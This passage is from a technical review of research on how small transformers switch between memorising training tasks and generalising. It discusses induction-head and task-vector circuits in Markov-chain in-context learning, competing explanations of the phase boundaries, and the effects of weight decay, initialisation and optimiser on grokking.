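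| Setting changed | Chains needed |
|---|---|
| None (width 64, ten symbols) | 64 |
| Width 256 | 1,024 |
| MLP hidden layer one sixteenth of its usual size | 32 |
| MLP hidden layer four times its usual size | More than 64 |
| Learned position information instead of rotary (a fixed scheme) | 256 |
| 1 or 16 attention heads | Little change |
| Two symbols instead of ten | Almost never appears, even with 2,048 |

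Making the network four times as wide raised the requirement sixteenfold. A wider network should be at least as able to form an induction head, so Park and colleagues conclude that it learned to memorise sooner. The results for the MLP support this conclusion, because they expected the memorised chains to be in the MLP.

The effect of width depends on what researchers hold constant. Park and colleagues gave every network the same computing budget. A network four times as wide has about sixteen times as many weights, so it trained for only about one sixteenth as many steps, yet it still memorised more. When they instead stopped all networks after 10,000 steps, the wider ones did better on new chains, as Kirsch and co-authors had reported in 2022. Park and colleagues regard the equal-step comparison as confounded, because larger networks learn faster per step. Their objection is fair if the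 question is how to spend a fixed budget. Comparing the whole course of training at each width would better show the effect of width itself.

The sixteenfold shift may not continue at larger sizes. Raventós and colleagues found that extra width raised the threshold in their smaller network but had no effect in the larger one. They suggest that the larger network was already past the point where capacity matters. They also searched for the best learning rate, whereas Park and colleagues report a single rate, so part of the difference could come from tuning.

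With two symbols, a transition matrix has only two free numbers, compared with 90 for ten symbols. A couple of thousand two-symbol chains cover the possibilities densely, and a network can memorise them easily. Almost any new chain has a close match in the training set, so a network that memorises handles new chains almost as well as one that generalises, and the distinction between the two matters less in practice.

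The unigram memorising phase disappeared when Park and colleagues encoded the sequence differently. They replaced the ten tokens with 110, so that each token after the first represented the latest pair of symbols. The prediction problem was the same, but the network no longer needed attention to assemble pairs. Bigram memorising was then no harder to learn than unigram memorising, and it gave better predictions. Changing how data are presented to a network can therefore change which algorithms it learns, even if the task stays the same.

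### The circuits behind the four phases

Park and colleagues looked for memorised chains in the weights of the second MLP. For each row of a transition matrix, they searched for the neuron whose effect on the output matched it best. Some of the many neurons will match by chance, so training chains need to be compared with unseen ones. With 4 training chains, the average KL divergence was 0.09 for training chains and 0.17 for unseen ones. With 64, the figures were 0.11 and 0.13, which is only weak evidence that single neurons store memorised rows. Park and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and leave causal tests to later work.

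Gibson and colleagues carried out such tests. Their readouts of the attention patterns changed at nearly the same places on the map as the output comparison did. They used the circuit tracing described earlier to keep the most important of 23 connections. To check a circuit, they cut everything outside it at once and measured how much the predictions changed.

| Phase | First attention layer | Second attention layer | MLPs |
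|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram generalising | Averages the whole sequence | Not needed | The first turns the average into logits |
| Unigram memorising | Averages the whole sequence | Minor role | Both combine the average with the current symbol to recall a chain |
| Bigram generalising | Attends to the preceding symbol | Finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol | The first prepares the pairs, the second produces logits |
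| Bigram memorising | Attends to the preceding symbol | Averages the whole sequence | The first encodes each pair, the second recalls the transition probabilities |

The bigram generalising circuit is a textbook induction head, except that its matching step reads mainly from the first MLP, which an induction head doesn't strictly need. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the MLP may clean up the pair information first.

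The bigram memorising circuit was new. It turns each neighbouring pair into a vector, averages these vectors over the sequence, and uses the average to predict:

$$\varphi_n = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first MLP supplies the encoding $\lambda$ and the second supplies the decoder $\psi$. The average $\varphi_n$ is called a task vector because it identifies the chain that generated the sequence.

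The encoding has to be non-linear. If it were a sum of one vector for each symbol in the pair, the average would depend only on how often each symbol occurs, and the forward and backward chains from the earlier example would have the same task vector. Attention layers move information linearly once the attention weights are set, so the network needs an MLP between the attention layers.

In the patching experiment described earlier, a task vector from one chain changed the predictions on another. The new predictions matched those of a bigram memorising predictor that took the chain from the donor sequence and the current symbol from the receiving one, which shows that the circuit gets the chain from the task vector and the current symbol separately. Patching the output of the first attention layer had a similar effect in the unigram memorising phase.

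A task vector could hold either the identity of the chain or the pair frequencies from which to work it out. To find out which, Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from the task vectors, and compared the results with decoders used on vectors optimised to hold the other kind. When the number of chains was small enough for the network's width, the task vectors carried more information about identity than the comparison vectors did, but they never carried more about the pair frequencies. The task vectors therefore mainly represent which training chains are likely.

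The evidence for this circuit is weaker with 64 and 128 training chains, on either side of the lower boundary. Networks restricted to the traced connections performed poorly in both cases, and restoring more connections improved performance only gradually. Patching the task vector still worked, so the overall structure seems right but the list of connections is incomplete. Parts of an earlier circuit may remain. Park and colleagues asked whether the induction head survives unused after a network returns to memorising, but left the question open.

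A task vector can also support generalisation. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers whose second attention layer could only average, which rules out an induction head. Once the width reached about 100, enough to store a frequency for each of the 100 possible pairs, all four phases appeared again. Two networks can therefore make the same bigram-generalising predictions with different circuits.

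## Explaining where a boundary lies

A map shows where the algorithm changed in the runs that researchers trained. To predict the boundary for other settings, they need to know what determines its position. Zhong and colleagues explained the boundary between the Clock and the Pizza only qualitatively, in terms of what attention and the linear layers can each compute. Researchers have used equations to explain the boundaries between memorising and generalising. One explanation depends on how fast circuits form, another on how much a network can store, and a third on a trade-off between fit and complexity.

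The Markov-chain map has two thresholds that need explaining, one at about 94 training chains and the other at an estimated 7,000. Between them, networks generalise for a while and then return to memorising.

### Speed: which circuit becomes useful first

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold by the order in which two circuits become useful. They treat the network's prediction as a mixture:

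$$\hat\pi = \vartheta\,\hat\pi_1 + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_2$$

Here $\hat\pi_1$ and $\hat\pi_2$ are the probabilities that the two circuits give to the symbol that actually comes next, and $\vartheta$ is the weight on the first circuit. Training lowers the loss, $-\log\hat\pi$. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\vartheta$ gives

$$\frac{d\vartheta}{dt} \propto \frac{\hat\pi_1 - \hat\pi_2}{\hat\pi}$$

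so the weight shifts towards whichever circuit currently predicts better. If the circuits have separate parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, these change at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} \propto \frac{\vartheta}{\hat\pi}\,\frac{\partial\hat\pi_1}{\partial\theta_1}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} \propto \frac{1-\vartheta}{\hat\pi}\,\frac{\partial\hat\pi_2}{\partial\theta_2}$$

If an early lead raises $\vartheta$ to 0.9, the leading circuit's gradient is multiplied by 0.9 and the other's by 0.1, so the trailing circuit also improves more slowly. If $\vartheta$ adjusts faster than the circuits do, a small early difference can determine which one develops, even if the other would have predicted better after full training. Gibson and colleagues call this a kinetic competition.

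The number of chains matters because it affects the timing. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, whereas the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. The threshold $K_1^*$ is roughly the number of chains at which the two times are equal:

$$\tau_{\text{memorise}}(K_1^*) = \tau_{\text{generalise}}$$

Memorising can still appear later when there are more than 94 chains, because the slower circuit's gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish. Training doesn't similarly push networks with fewer chains to switch to generalising, because memorising already gives them a lower training loss. With 128 chains, an ideal bigram memorising predictor comes close to its best loss after about 100 symbols of context, while the bigram generalising predictor needs about 10,000 symbols to do comparably well.

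Each seed has its own threshold, which Gibson and colleagues located by binary search. They trained networks on different numbers of chains and checked whether an induction head formed within 10,000 steps. When they aligned the curves of 16 seeds at their thresholds, the switch was steep. A map that pools seeds can therefore show a blurred boundary even if every seed switches abruptly.

They also trained networks from 64 seeds on 94 chains. Some networks formed an induction head early, and others still had none after 50,000 steps. Averaging the readout over these seeds would suggest a half-formed induction head, but few of the networks had one.

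The split fits a process that amplifies small early differences, but it doesn't show that learning speed is the cause. To test that, Gibson and colleagues separately changed how fast the network learned each circuit, using four seeds. In one intervention, they cut the gradient through the first layer's attention to the preceding symbol to a tenth of its size. This slowed the learning of that step of the induction head without changing how the network computed its predictions. They also added training steps to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled.

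In the other intervention, they gave the second MLP a learned vector that identified the true chain, so the network no longer had to work it out from the context. Memorising became faster, and the threshold rose about tenfold. In control runs, each intervention had little effect on the circuit it wasn't meant to change.

Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test, because it leaves the data, the architecture and the best achievable losses unchanged. Supplying the chain's identity also makes memorising more accurate. As chains are added, an ideal unigram memorising predictor gets worse because the chains become harder to tell apart, and its training loss eventually rises above that of the bigram generalising predictor. A network given the identity doesn't have this problem, so part of the tenfold shift could come from a better fit rather than greater speed.

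### When the induction head appears

Predicting the lower threshold from the speed explanation requires knowing how long an induction head takes to form. Gibson and colleagues derive this time for an unlimited supply of chains, where the network cannot memorise them. All symbols are statistically alike in that case, so the researchers could reduce the transformer to an attention-only network with eight parameters plus position biases. Two quantities accounted for nearly all of the learning: $\delta$ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the preceding symbol, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the second layer attends to positions whose stored symbol matches the current one.

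Neither seems useful without the other. Storing the preceding symbol doesn't help if the second layer ignores it, and matching fails if the first layer hasn't stored it. A rough calculation therefore gives a loss that depends on the product $\beta\delta$ and is flat at the starting point, where both are zero. It also can't explain why both become positive, since two negative values have the same product. A more careful calculation finds two weak slopes:

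$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $N$ is the sequence length, $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$ grows like $\log N$, and $I$ and $F_1$ are positive constants that depend on the distribution of chains.

The slope in $\delta$ arises because a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was at two steps earlier. Attending to the preceding symbol therefore helps a little to predict the next one. With ten symbols, $F_1$ is only about 0.08.

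The slope in $\beta$ comes from the first layer, which at this stage averages all symbols up to each position. At earlier occurrences of a symbol that often follows the current one, this average contains slightly more of the current symbol than elsewhere, so even a weak match directs the second layer to useful positions. The excess at position $i$ is about $1/i$, and summing it over positions gives $H_N$.

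Both quantities grow slowly throughout the plateau, while the loss hardly changes. Once they are around 1, the exponential function in softmax attention makes the loss fall steeply, so their gradual growth leads to a drop that looks sudden.

Since $\beta$ grows faster, it mainly sets the timing. If the network predicts only the symbol after a sequence of fixed length, the formation time grows as $N/\log N$. If it predicts every symbol in the sequence, as in the mapped runs, the time grows as $N/(\log N)^2$. Increasing the number of symbols from 256 to 1,024 should then multiply the formation time by about 3.2 in the first case and 2.6 in the second.

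To test the theory, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last symbol of each sequence at random, which removes the slope in $\delta$ but keeps the one in $\beta$. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ grew with the square of time. The $N/\log N$ law also held in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP.

They then tried a less restricted network with learned embeddings and attention matrices, using three seeds per setting. The results depended on the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and on how the network represented position.

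| Position information | Optimiser | Does the predicted growth with length hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned bias for each distance | SGD (plain gradient steps) | Yes, in both training setups |
| Learned bias for each distance | AdamW, predicting every symbol | No, the time is roughly constant |
| Learned bias for each distance | AdamW, fixed length | Time still varies with length, which they attribute to noise from small batches |
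| Rotary | AdamW | No |

AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Longer sequences produce weaker gradients, but this division can cancel the difference. The theory assumes that the network can adjust position separately from content, but it can't do so with rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors used to compare symbols. Even with SGD, training departed from the simple growth laws when the initial weights were very small.

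The networks on Gibson and colleagues' map used AdamW and rotary encoding, so the timing law doesn't apply to them. The law also can't yet provide the $\tau_{\text{generalise}}$ needed to calculate the threshold of 94. The networks may still follow the same general pattern of a slow drift followed by a steep drop.

Some evidence from language models supports this. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples most influenced the formation of induction heads. These examples were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared abruptly. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones when swapped into the 100 steps in which the heads emerged. Masking 95% of the examples in those steps did not stop the heads from forming.

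The details vary with the task. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held selected internal signals fixed throughout training on synthetic data. They found three interacting subcircuits behind the abrupt change, whereas Gibson and colleagues' theory has two quantities. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) derives a formation time for contexts made of item-label pairs, which grows with the square of the number of pairs. A context four times as long would take 16 times as long, instead of 3.2 times. The two results don't contradict each other because the tasks differ, but a growth law derived for one task may not hold for another.

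### Capacity: how much a network can store

Speed alone can't explain the upper threshold, because a slow memorising circuit would still take over eventually if it lowered the loss. Gibson and colleagues suggest that, above some number of chains, networks can't memorise well enough to lower the loss.

They measured how long bigram generalising lasted, from the sudden drop in loss until the training loss fell below that of the ideal bigram generalising predictor. Only memorising can achieve that lower loss. They fitted the durations with a power law:

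$$\Delta\tau_K \propto (K_2^* - K)^{-\gamma}$$

where $K$ is the number of chains. The best fit had $\gamma \approx 2$ and $K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$, the number at which the duration becomes infinite.

This estimate is uncertain. Gibson and colleagues fitted a power law plus a linear offset to the medians of four seeds. The sweep they describe stops at 1,024 chains. If the fit used only those runs, the threshold is almost seven times the largest number they tested. Between 128 and 1,024 chains, the power law by itself rises by only about a third, so a curve that never becomes infinite might fit about as well.

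A second method gave about 5,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorised if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than the generalising predictor's. They chose this margin because networks trained on unlimited chains varied by about that much by chance. Networks trained on more than about 256 chains memorised only some of them, and the share fell as more were added. If the decline is extended in a straight line, the share reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates roughly agree, but both are extrapolated from the same kind of network, and the slope of the decline depends on the margin.

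A storage limit is plausible because the network has about 91,000 weights, while 7,000 chains with ten symbols have 630,000 free transition probabilities. But it doesn't explain why the memorised share would reach zero. A network with room for a fixed number of chains could memorise that many and use its induction head for the rest, so the share would shrink as chains were added but never reach zero.

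Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit mainly to retrieval, the step in which the second MLP turns a task vector into transition probabilities. They tested this in a simplified network that encodes pairs, averages the results and decodes the average. Adding a hidden layer to the decoder raised the number of chains at which memorising stopped being worthwhile from around 100 to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the encoder barely changed it. A longer task vector also raised this number.

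These experiments support the view that retrieval is the bottleneck, but they don't reproduce the estimate of 7,000. The full transformer's second MLP has one hidden layer, and the stripped-down network with one hidden layer reached its limit at around 100 chains.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the boundary without referring to circuits. They model training as Bayesian inference, in which the weight on a hypothesis depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the data. The two hypotheses are the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$. The model's prediction for a context $s$ is

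$$h(s) = \sigma(\eta)\,M(s) + (1-\sigma(\eta))\,G(s), \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

After $t$ training steps on $K$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of memorising are

$$\eta(t,K) = c\,t^{1-a}\,\big[L_G(K) - L_M(K)\big] - \ln 2\,\big[C_M(K)^b - C_G(K)^b\big]$$

$L$ is a predictor's average loss on training sequences and $C$ is its complexity. The numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the formula to trained networks.

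The loss term measures the evidence from training. Under a predictor with average loss $L$, the probability of $n$ observations is $e^{-nL}$, so each observation raises the odds of the better predictor on average. An ideal Bayesian learner would use every observation fully, but networks gain less from each additional one, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace $n$ with an effective number of observations, $c\,t^{1-a}$.

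The other part assumes that networks start with a bias towards simple solutions, giving a predictor of complexity $C$ a prior weight of $2^{-C^b}$. Exact complexity, the length of the shortest program for a predictor, cannot be computed, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and used the smallest file size. The memorising predictor has to store a table of all the training tasks, so its file grows with $K$.

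Fading generalisation follows from the formula. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the simpler generalising predictor. The evidence for memorising builds up because it has the lower training loss, and the balance tips when $\eta = 0$:

$$t^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(C_M^b - C_G^b\big)}{c\,(L_G - L_M)}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-a}}$$

If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time before a network returned to memorising. Adding tasks makes memorising more complex and can also shrink its loss advantage, so $t^*$ grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

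Wurgaft and colleagues tested the model on the urn task, linear regression and classification, with 4 to 4,096 tasks. They drew 72 maps with different context lengths, task dimensions and MLP widths, each from 11 training runs. For each map, they fitted the three numbers on 80% of the combinations of task count and training time and kept the rest for testing.

| Task | Agreement with the networks' predictions | Correlation with the networks' position between $G$ and $M$ |
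|---|---|---|
| Urns | Rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | $R^2$ = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 agreement | 0.98 |

This is a close match for only three fitted parameters, and removing any of them made the match worse. Park and colleagues instead fitted a separate set of mixture weights at every point on their map, so their method can describe a boundary but not predict one. However, the held-back points came from the same maps as the fitted ones, which makes them an easier test than a new architecture or task.

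The model also has limits that the averages don't show. It implies that an untrained network generalises almost perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues left out the period before a mixture of the two predictors described the network well. In three classification conditions, both predictors compressed to about the same size when there were few tasks, so the model couldn't explain why the networks memorised. The researchers multiplied the generalising predictor's size by five in those conditions to get a good fit.

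The urn task, with up to ten million training steps, was a harder test of the fading formula. The formula predicted the timing of the earlier switches well, but the last two came later than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards memorising before they reached it, which can't happen under the model. Gradually lowering the learning rate helped in some runs. In regression, this worked with 500 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate rises to its full value, but not with 5,000.

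The model can also describe the effect of size. Networks with wider MLPs memorised more, and the fitted value of $b$ fell exponentially with width, meaning a smaller penalty for complexity. The model predicts this effect only if researchers use the trend to choose $b$ for a new width before training networks of that width.

### Telling the explanations apart

Many results fit all three explanations. For example, Park and colleagues found that wider networks need more chains to generalise, but this doesn't favour any of the three. A wider network might memorise more because it memorises faster, because it has more capacity or because it has a smaller penalty for complexity.

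A threshold in the number of tasks is also weak evidence for an explanation, because even a simplified model of training can produce one. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. A good explanation has to account for where the threshold lies and what would move it.

The explanations do disagree about some experiments.

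| Experiment | Speed | Capacity | Fit and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the induction head without changing the data | Lower threshold rises | Upper threshold stays put | No change unless the fitted numbers change |
| Train many seeds at the lower threshold | Networks split into two groups | No prediction | Each network has a similar mixture |
| Train on more and more chains | Memorising takes longer | Memorising stops at a fixed number | Memorising is only delayed while it has a lower loss |

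Gibson and colleagues' results favour learning speed as the explanation for the lower threshold. Runs with different random seeds learned different predictors, and slowing the formation of one circuit moved the boundary even though both predictors kept the same loss and complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues could fit new values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the slowed networks, but their model would not have predicted the shift. It may still suit their own tasks, where the change is more gradual. The networks in their urn task have only one layer and never form an induction head. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the model could cover all four Markov-chain predictors, but they leave this to future work.

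Temporarily delaying the induction head would test the two accounts more directly. Researchers could train networks on about 150 chains, enough for most to generalise first. They would block the first layer's attention to the preceding symbol until unigram memorising appears, then remove the block. If early leads decide the outcome, many networks should keep memorising and never form an induction head. If the outcome depends only on fit, complexity and the amount of training, they should soon behave like networks that were never blocked. The researchers would have to fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ on ordinary runs beforehand, so that they couldn't adjust the model to match the result.

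Researchers disagree about whether generalisation can last indefinitely above the upper threshold. Raventós and colleagues concluded that it does above their threshold for regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks above that threshold were approaching both the generalising and the memorising predictor, in some cases the memorising one faster. They argue that the networks would probably return to memorising if training continued long enough. In their formula, the time this takes can become infinite only if memorising loses its advantage in training loss. They calculate that advantage for an ideal memorising predictor, whereas Gibson and colleagues' limit depends on what a real network can retrieve.

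Training on more chains could settle this for the Markov task. If the fitted power law is right and the offset is small, bigram generalising should last about 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,024, about 36 times as long with 6,000, and forever with 8,000. Under the trade-off formula, nothing special should happen to the duration at 7,000 chains. Repeating the runs with a deeper second MLP would provide another check, because a limit on retrieval should then move to a larger number of chains.

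## Varying weight decay, initialisation and optimiser

Researchers can move a network between memorising and generalising without changing the data. When several sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, weight decay, the size of the initial weights and the optimiser all affect which set the network learns.

### Two solutions with the same loss

Suppose a tiny network trains on ten inputs, and the right answer is always 1, for these inputs and for any new one. Its answer to input $i$ is

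$$f(i) = uv + m_i$$

All inputs share the weights $u$ and $v$, while $m_i$ is used only for input $i$. The network can memorise by setting all ten $m_i$ to 1 and the shared weights to 0. It can also learn the rule by setting $u = v = 1$ and every $m_i$ to 0. Both solutions have zero loss, but the squared weights add up to 10 in the first and 2 in the second. In its simplest form, weight decay adds $\lambda/2$ times this sum to the loss. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is 0.05 for memorising and 0.01 for the rule. For a new input, whose $m_i$ is still 0, the memorising solution outputs 0 and the rule outputs 1.

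Training usually ends at a mixture of the two. The table shows the answer to a new input after the network has fitted all ten training inputs exactly, with every $m_i$ starting at 0.

| $u$ and $v$ start at | Plain gradient descent | Equal steps for every weight | Plain gradient descent, weak decay, long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

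The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $v$, so shared weights that start small change slowly at first, and the $m_i$ account for more of the fit. The Adam optimiser takes roughly equal steps for every weight early in training, which removes most of the dependence on the starting point. Weak decay eventually removes this dependence entirely, because the exact fit with the smallest weights is $uv = 0.9$ and $m_i = 0.1$.

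Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* that small initial weights also have the advantage of favouring simpler functions, because they have to grow before the network can fit its data and tend to grow along a few shared directions. A network with large random weights is complex from the start and can fit its data with slight adjustments.

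### Maps over learning rate and weight decay

Weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient, so halving either doubles the number of steps needed for the same shrinkage. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) derive a boundary from this relationship in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. Their theory covers networks trained with squared error whose output scales as the $D$th power of the weights. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, $D = 2$.

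Weight decay keeps such a network from fitting its training data exactly. The fraction of the target that remains unfitted in direction $j$ is

$$\frac{D\lambda}{\Lambda_j + D\lambda}$$

where $\Lambda_j$ measures how strongly small weight changes can move the outputs in that direction. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $D = 2$, the fraction is 2% if $\Lambda_j = 1$ and 67% if $\Lambda_j = 0.01$. In modular addition, the directions that generalise are waves. The leftover error keeps strengthening them after training accuracy reaches 100%, while weight decay weakens them:

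$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt} \approx 2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda + 2\lambda} - \Lambda\right)$$

Here $y$ is the size of the wave in the target, and $a$ sets how strongly the error feeds back into $\Lambda$. When decay is weak, the growth rate is proportional to $\lambda$. Time $t$ is $\eta$ times the number of steps, so progress depends on $\eta\lambda$ times that number. If the network generalises once $\Lambda$ passes a threshold, the lowest learning rate that achieves this within $T$ steps is

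$$\eta_* \propto \frac{1}{\lambda T}$$

Stronger weight decay makes $\Lambda$ level off below the threshold, so the network never generalises. Even stronger decay prevents it from fitting the training data. Very high learning rates make training unstable.

Pracher and colleagues tested the boundary between memorising and grokking on addition modulo 23, using 7,560 two-layer networks and 1,890 one-block transformers. The transformers covered 42 learning rates and 45 weight decays. For both architectures, the boundary closely followed the curve $\eta = A/\lambda$ when weight decay was weak, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $A$ is a constant. This held for the transformers even though their outputs don't scale as the theory assumes.

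The labels on these maps are based only on accuracy. The evidence of a mechanism comes from a separate network that adds modulo 97. Its wave patterns sharpened between steps 3,000 and 20,000, mostly after training accuracy had levelled off. Pracher and colleagues fitted the constants in their curves to the observed boundaries, so the maps test the shape of each boundary but do not measure how far the waves had grown. The researchers also note that linear models, which learn no new features, can show the same $1/(\eta\lambda)$ timing.

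The $T$ in the formula implies that much of the memorising region consists of runs that stopped too early. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) offers a different explanation for a similar map, also labelled by accuracy. In that map, nearly every setting led to grokking at a weight decay of 1 or more, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. The paper conjectures that memorising is stable below some critical weight decay, in which case more training wouldn't help. Doubling the number of steps would help distinguish the two explanations. The learning rate at the boundary should halve if Pracher and colleagues are right, whereas a stable memorising region should stay where it is.

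*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) varied weight decay and network size while keeping the learning rate at 0.001. In the smallest transformers, almost no run generalised below a weight decay of about 0.016, but 90% to 100% of runs generalised between 0.1 and 2, a range that Verma calls developmental. At 10, every attention head had the same pattern and the networks collapsed. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 cut the time to generalise from 1,090 passes through the data to 83, a thirteenfold fall. If the time were exactly inversely proportional to weight decay, it would have fallen twentyfold.

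The threshold varies between experiments. Verma's main estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020, but a second experiment, which pooled four arithmetic operations, gave 0.0077 for networks of the same size, with an interval that doesn't overlap the first. With a weight decay of 1, networks with 0.82 million weights generalised reliably and those with 85 million collapsed, though the fixed learning rate may explain part of this difference. The developmental regime also doesn't always last, since 4 of 20 networks lost their ability to generalise within 20,000 passes.

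Verma's labels combine accuracy with a measure of how similar the attention heads are. This measure describes the network's internals but doesn't identify an algorithm. Resetting two of the eight heads during training left the heads more similar to one another, but all of those networks still generalised.

Maps based on accuracy also need a common definition of grokking. Liu and colleagues separate comprehension from grokking by how many steps validation accuracy lags behind training accuracy, whereas Tian and colleagues check whether validation accuracy is at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. If validation accuracy is 40% at that point and catches up fully 200 steps later, the run counts as comprehension under the first rule but as grokking under the second.

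### Finding the neurons that memorise

*To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) contains an older map with better evidence for its labels. The researchers trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. A network can reproduce the wrong answers only by memorising them. With 35% of the training answers wrong and no regularisation, networks scored close to 100% in both training and testing, so they had memorised the errors and also learned addition. With enough weight decay, test accuracy stayed at 100% but training accuracy settled near 65%, because the networks gave the true sum even where the training data had a wrong one.

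To find the parts responsible, Doshi and colleagues measured how closely each neuron's weights follow a single wave. If $\tilde{U}_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in a weight vector, the readout is

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde{U}_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde{U}_k|^2\right)^2}$$

The score is high for a vector dominated by one frequency and low for one spread over many. The networks that both memorised and generalised had two separate groups of neurons. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on the memorised wrong answers but left test accuracy high, while removing the highest-scoring neurons first had the opposite effect. The map's regions are still defined by accuracy, but this intervention links memorising and generalising to particular neurons.

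It also shows that different training settings can produce the same scores in different ways. Weight decay and dropout converted memorising neurons into wave-like ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, kept the memorising neurons but weakened their signals.

### Initialisation scale

In an early map from 2024, Zhang and colleagues varied initialisation scale and depth. Their networks received a number $x$ followed by two operations, chosen from adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. In training, 14 of the 16 ordered pairs had correct answers. The pair "subtract 2, then subtract 8" was deliberately given the wrong answer, $x - 6$ instead of $x - 10$, and the reverse pair never appeared. When tested on the reverse pair, a network that applies the operations one after the other outputs $x - 10$, while one that copies the answer from the original order outputs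 $x - 6$.

Small initial weights led to $x - 10$ and larger ones to $x - 6$. Deep networks with large initial weights failed even on pairs they had seen. Networks are labelled as copying or composing according to which answer their outputs match, and Zhang and colleagues supported these labels by examining two-layer networks of each kind. In the copying network, the first attention layer merged the two operations, so a pair and its mirror image looked almost the same, and the second layer brought in the number. In the composing network, the first layer attached the number to each operation separately and the second combined the results. This is evidence of a mechanism, but it comes from attention patterns and vector similarities rather than interventions.

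Zhang and colleagues call the two solutions reasoning and memorising, which overstates the contrast. All four operations are additions or subtractions, so order makes no difference in any of the 14 correct pairs, and a network that treats mirrored pairs alike has learned a real regularity. The map also shows higher accuracy than a typical run would reach, because the researchers tried nine learning rates for each seed and kept the best accuracy for each answer separately. It therefore shows which answers a setting can produce when the learning rate suits them.

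Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, reached a different conclusion about initialisation scale on a related task. The network must apply two operations in turn, chosen from eight, each a random permutation of 16 symbols. It trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and is tested on the other 19. With constant weight decay, networks did best at moderate initialisation scales and at decays of 0.0003 to 0.001. Without weight decay, they failed at every scale.

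Ali then trained 12 networks with different random seeds at each of several initialisation scales. At the smallest scale, 8 of the 12 got more than half of the new combinations right, compared with all 12 at the largest. For a layer with 64 inputs, these two scales correspond to standard deviations of about 0.06 and 0.14, close to what Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for the "small" and "large" settings in one of their reasoning tests. Their advice to start with small weights therefore doesn't apply to every task. Ali's explanation, which resembles what happens in the tiny network above, is that the shared rule depends on a product of weights, so the network learns it slowly at first when those weights are small, but learns lookup tables at the same speed at any scale.

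### When weight decay acts

Ali also varied when weight decay was switched on. Each window lasted a quarter of training and used four times the constant decay, so the total decay was the same. The table gives accuracy on new combinations, averaged over three seeds.

| Weight decay applied | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| First quarter | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Windows in the middle | 0.85–0.93 | 0.46–0.54 |
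| Last quarter | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Throughout | 0.91 | 0.15 |

The labels are based only on accuracy. In the four-layer networks, decay in a middle window did much better than constant decay, but three seeds are few for such variable results. Of the nine runs with a middle window, four scored at least 0.65 and two scored below 0.20. Ali also kept the settings from the two-layer networks, so constant decay might do better at a strength chosen for four layers. Even with two layers, constant decay averaged 0.91 in one experiment and 0.77 in another with the same stated settings.

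Ali argues that early decay has no lasting effect because it shrinks the lookup tables and the shared rule alike. This is hard to reconcile with one experiment, in which shifting the decay window from steps 0–5,000 to steps 100–5,100 raised accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61. The windows differ only in steps 0–100 and 5,000–5,100, so decay must be harmful in the first interval or surprisingly helpful in the second. Training one model with decay in steps 100–5,000 and another with decay in steps 0–5,100 would show which.

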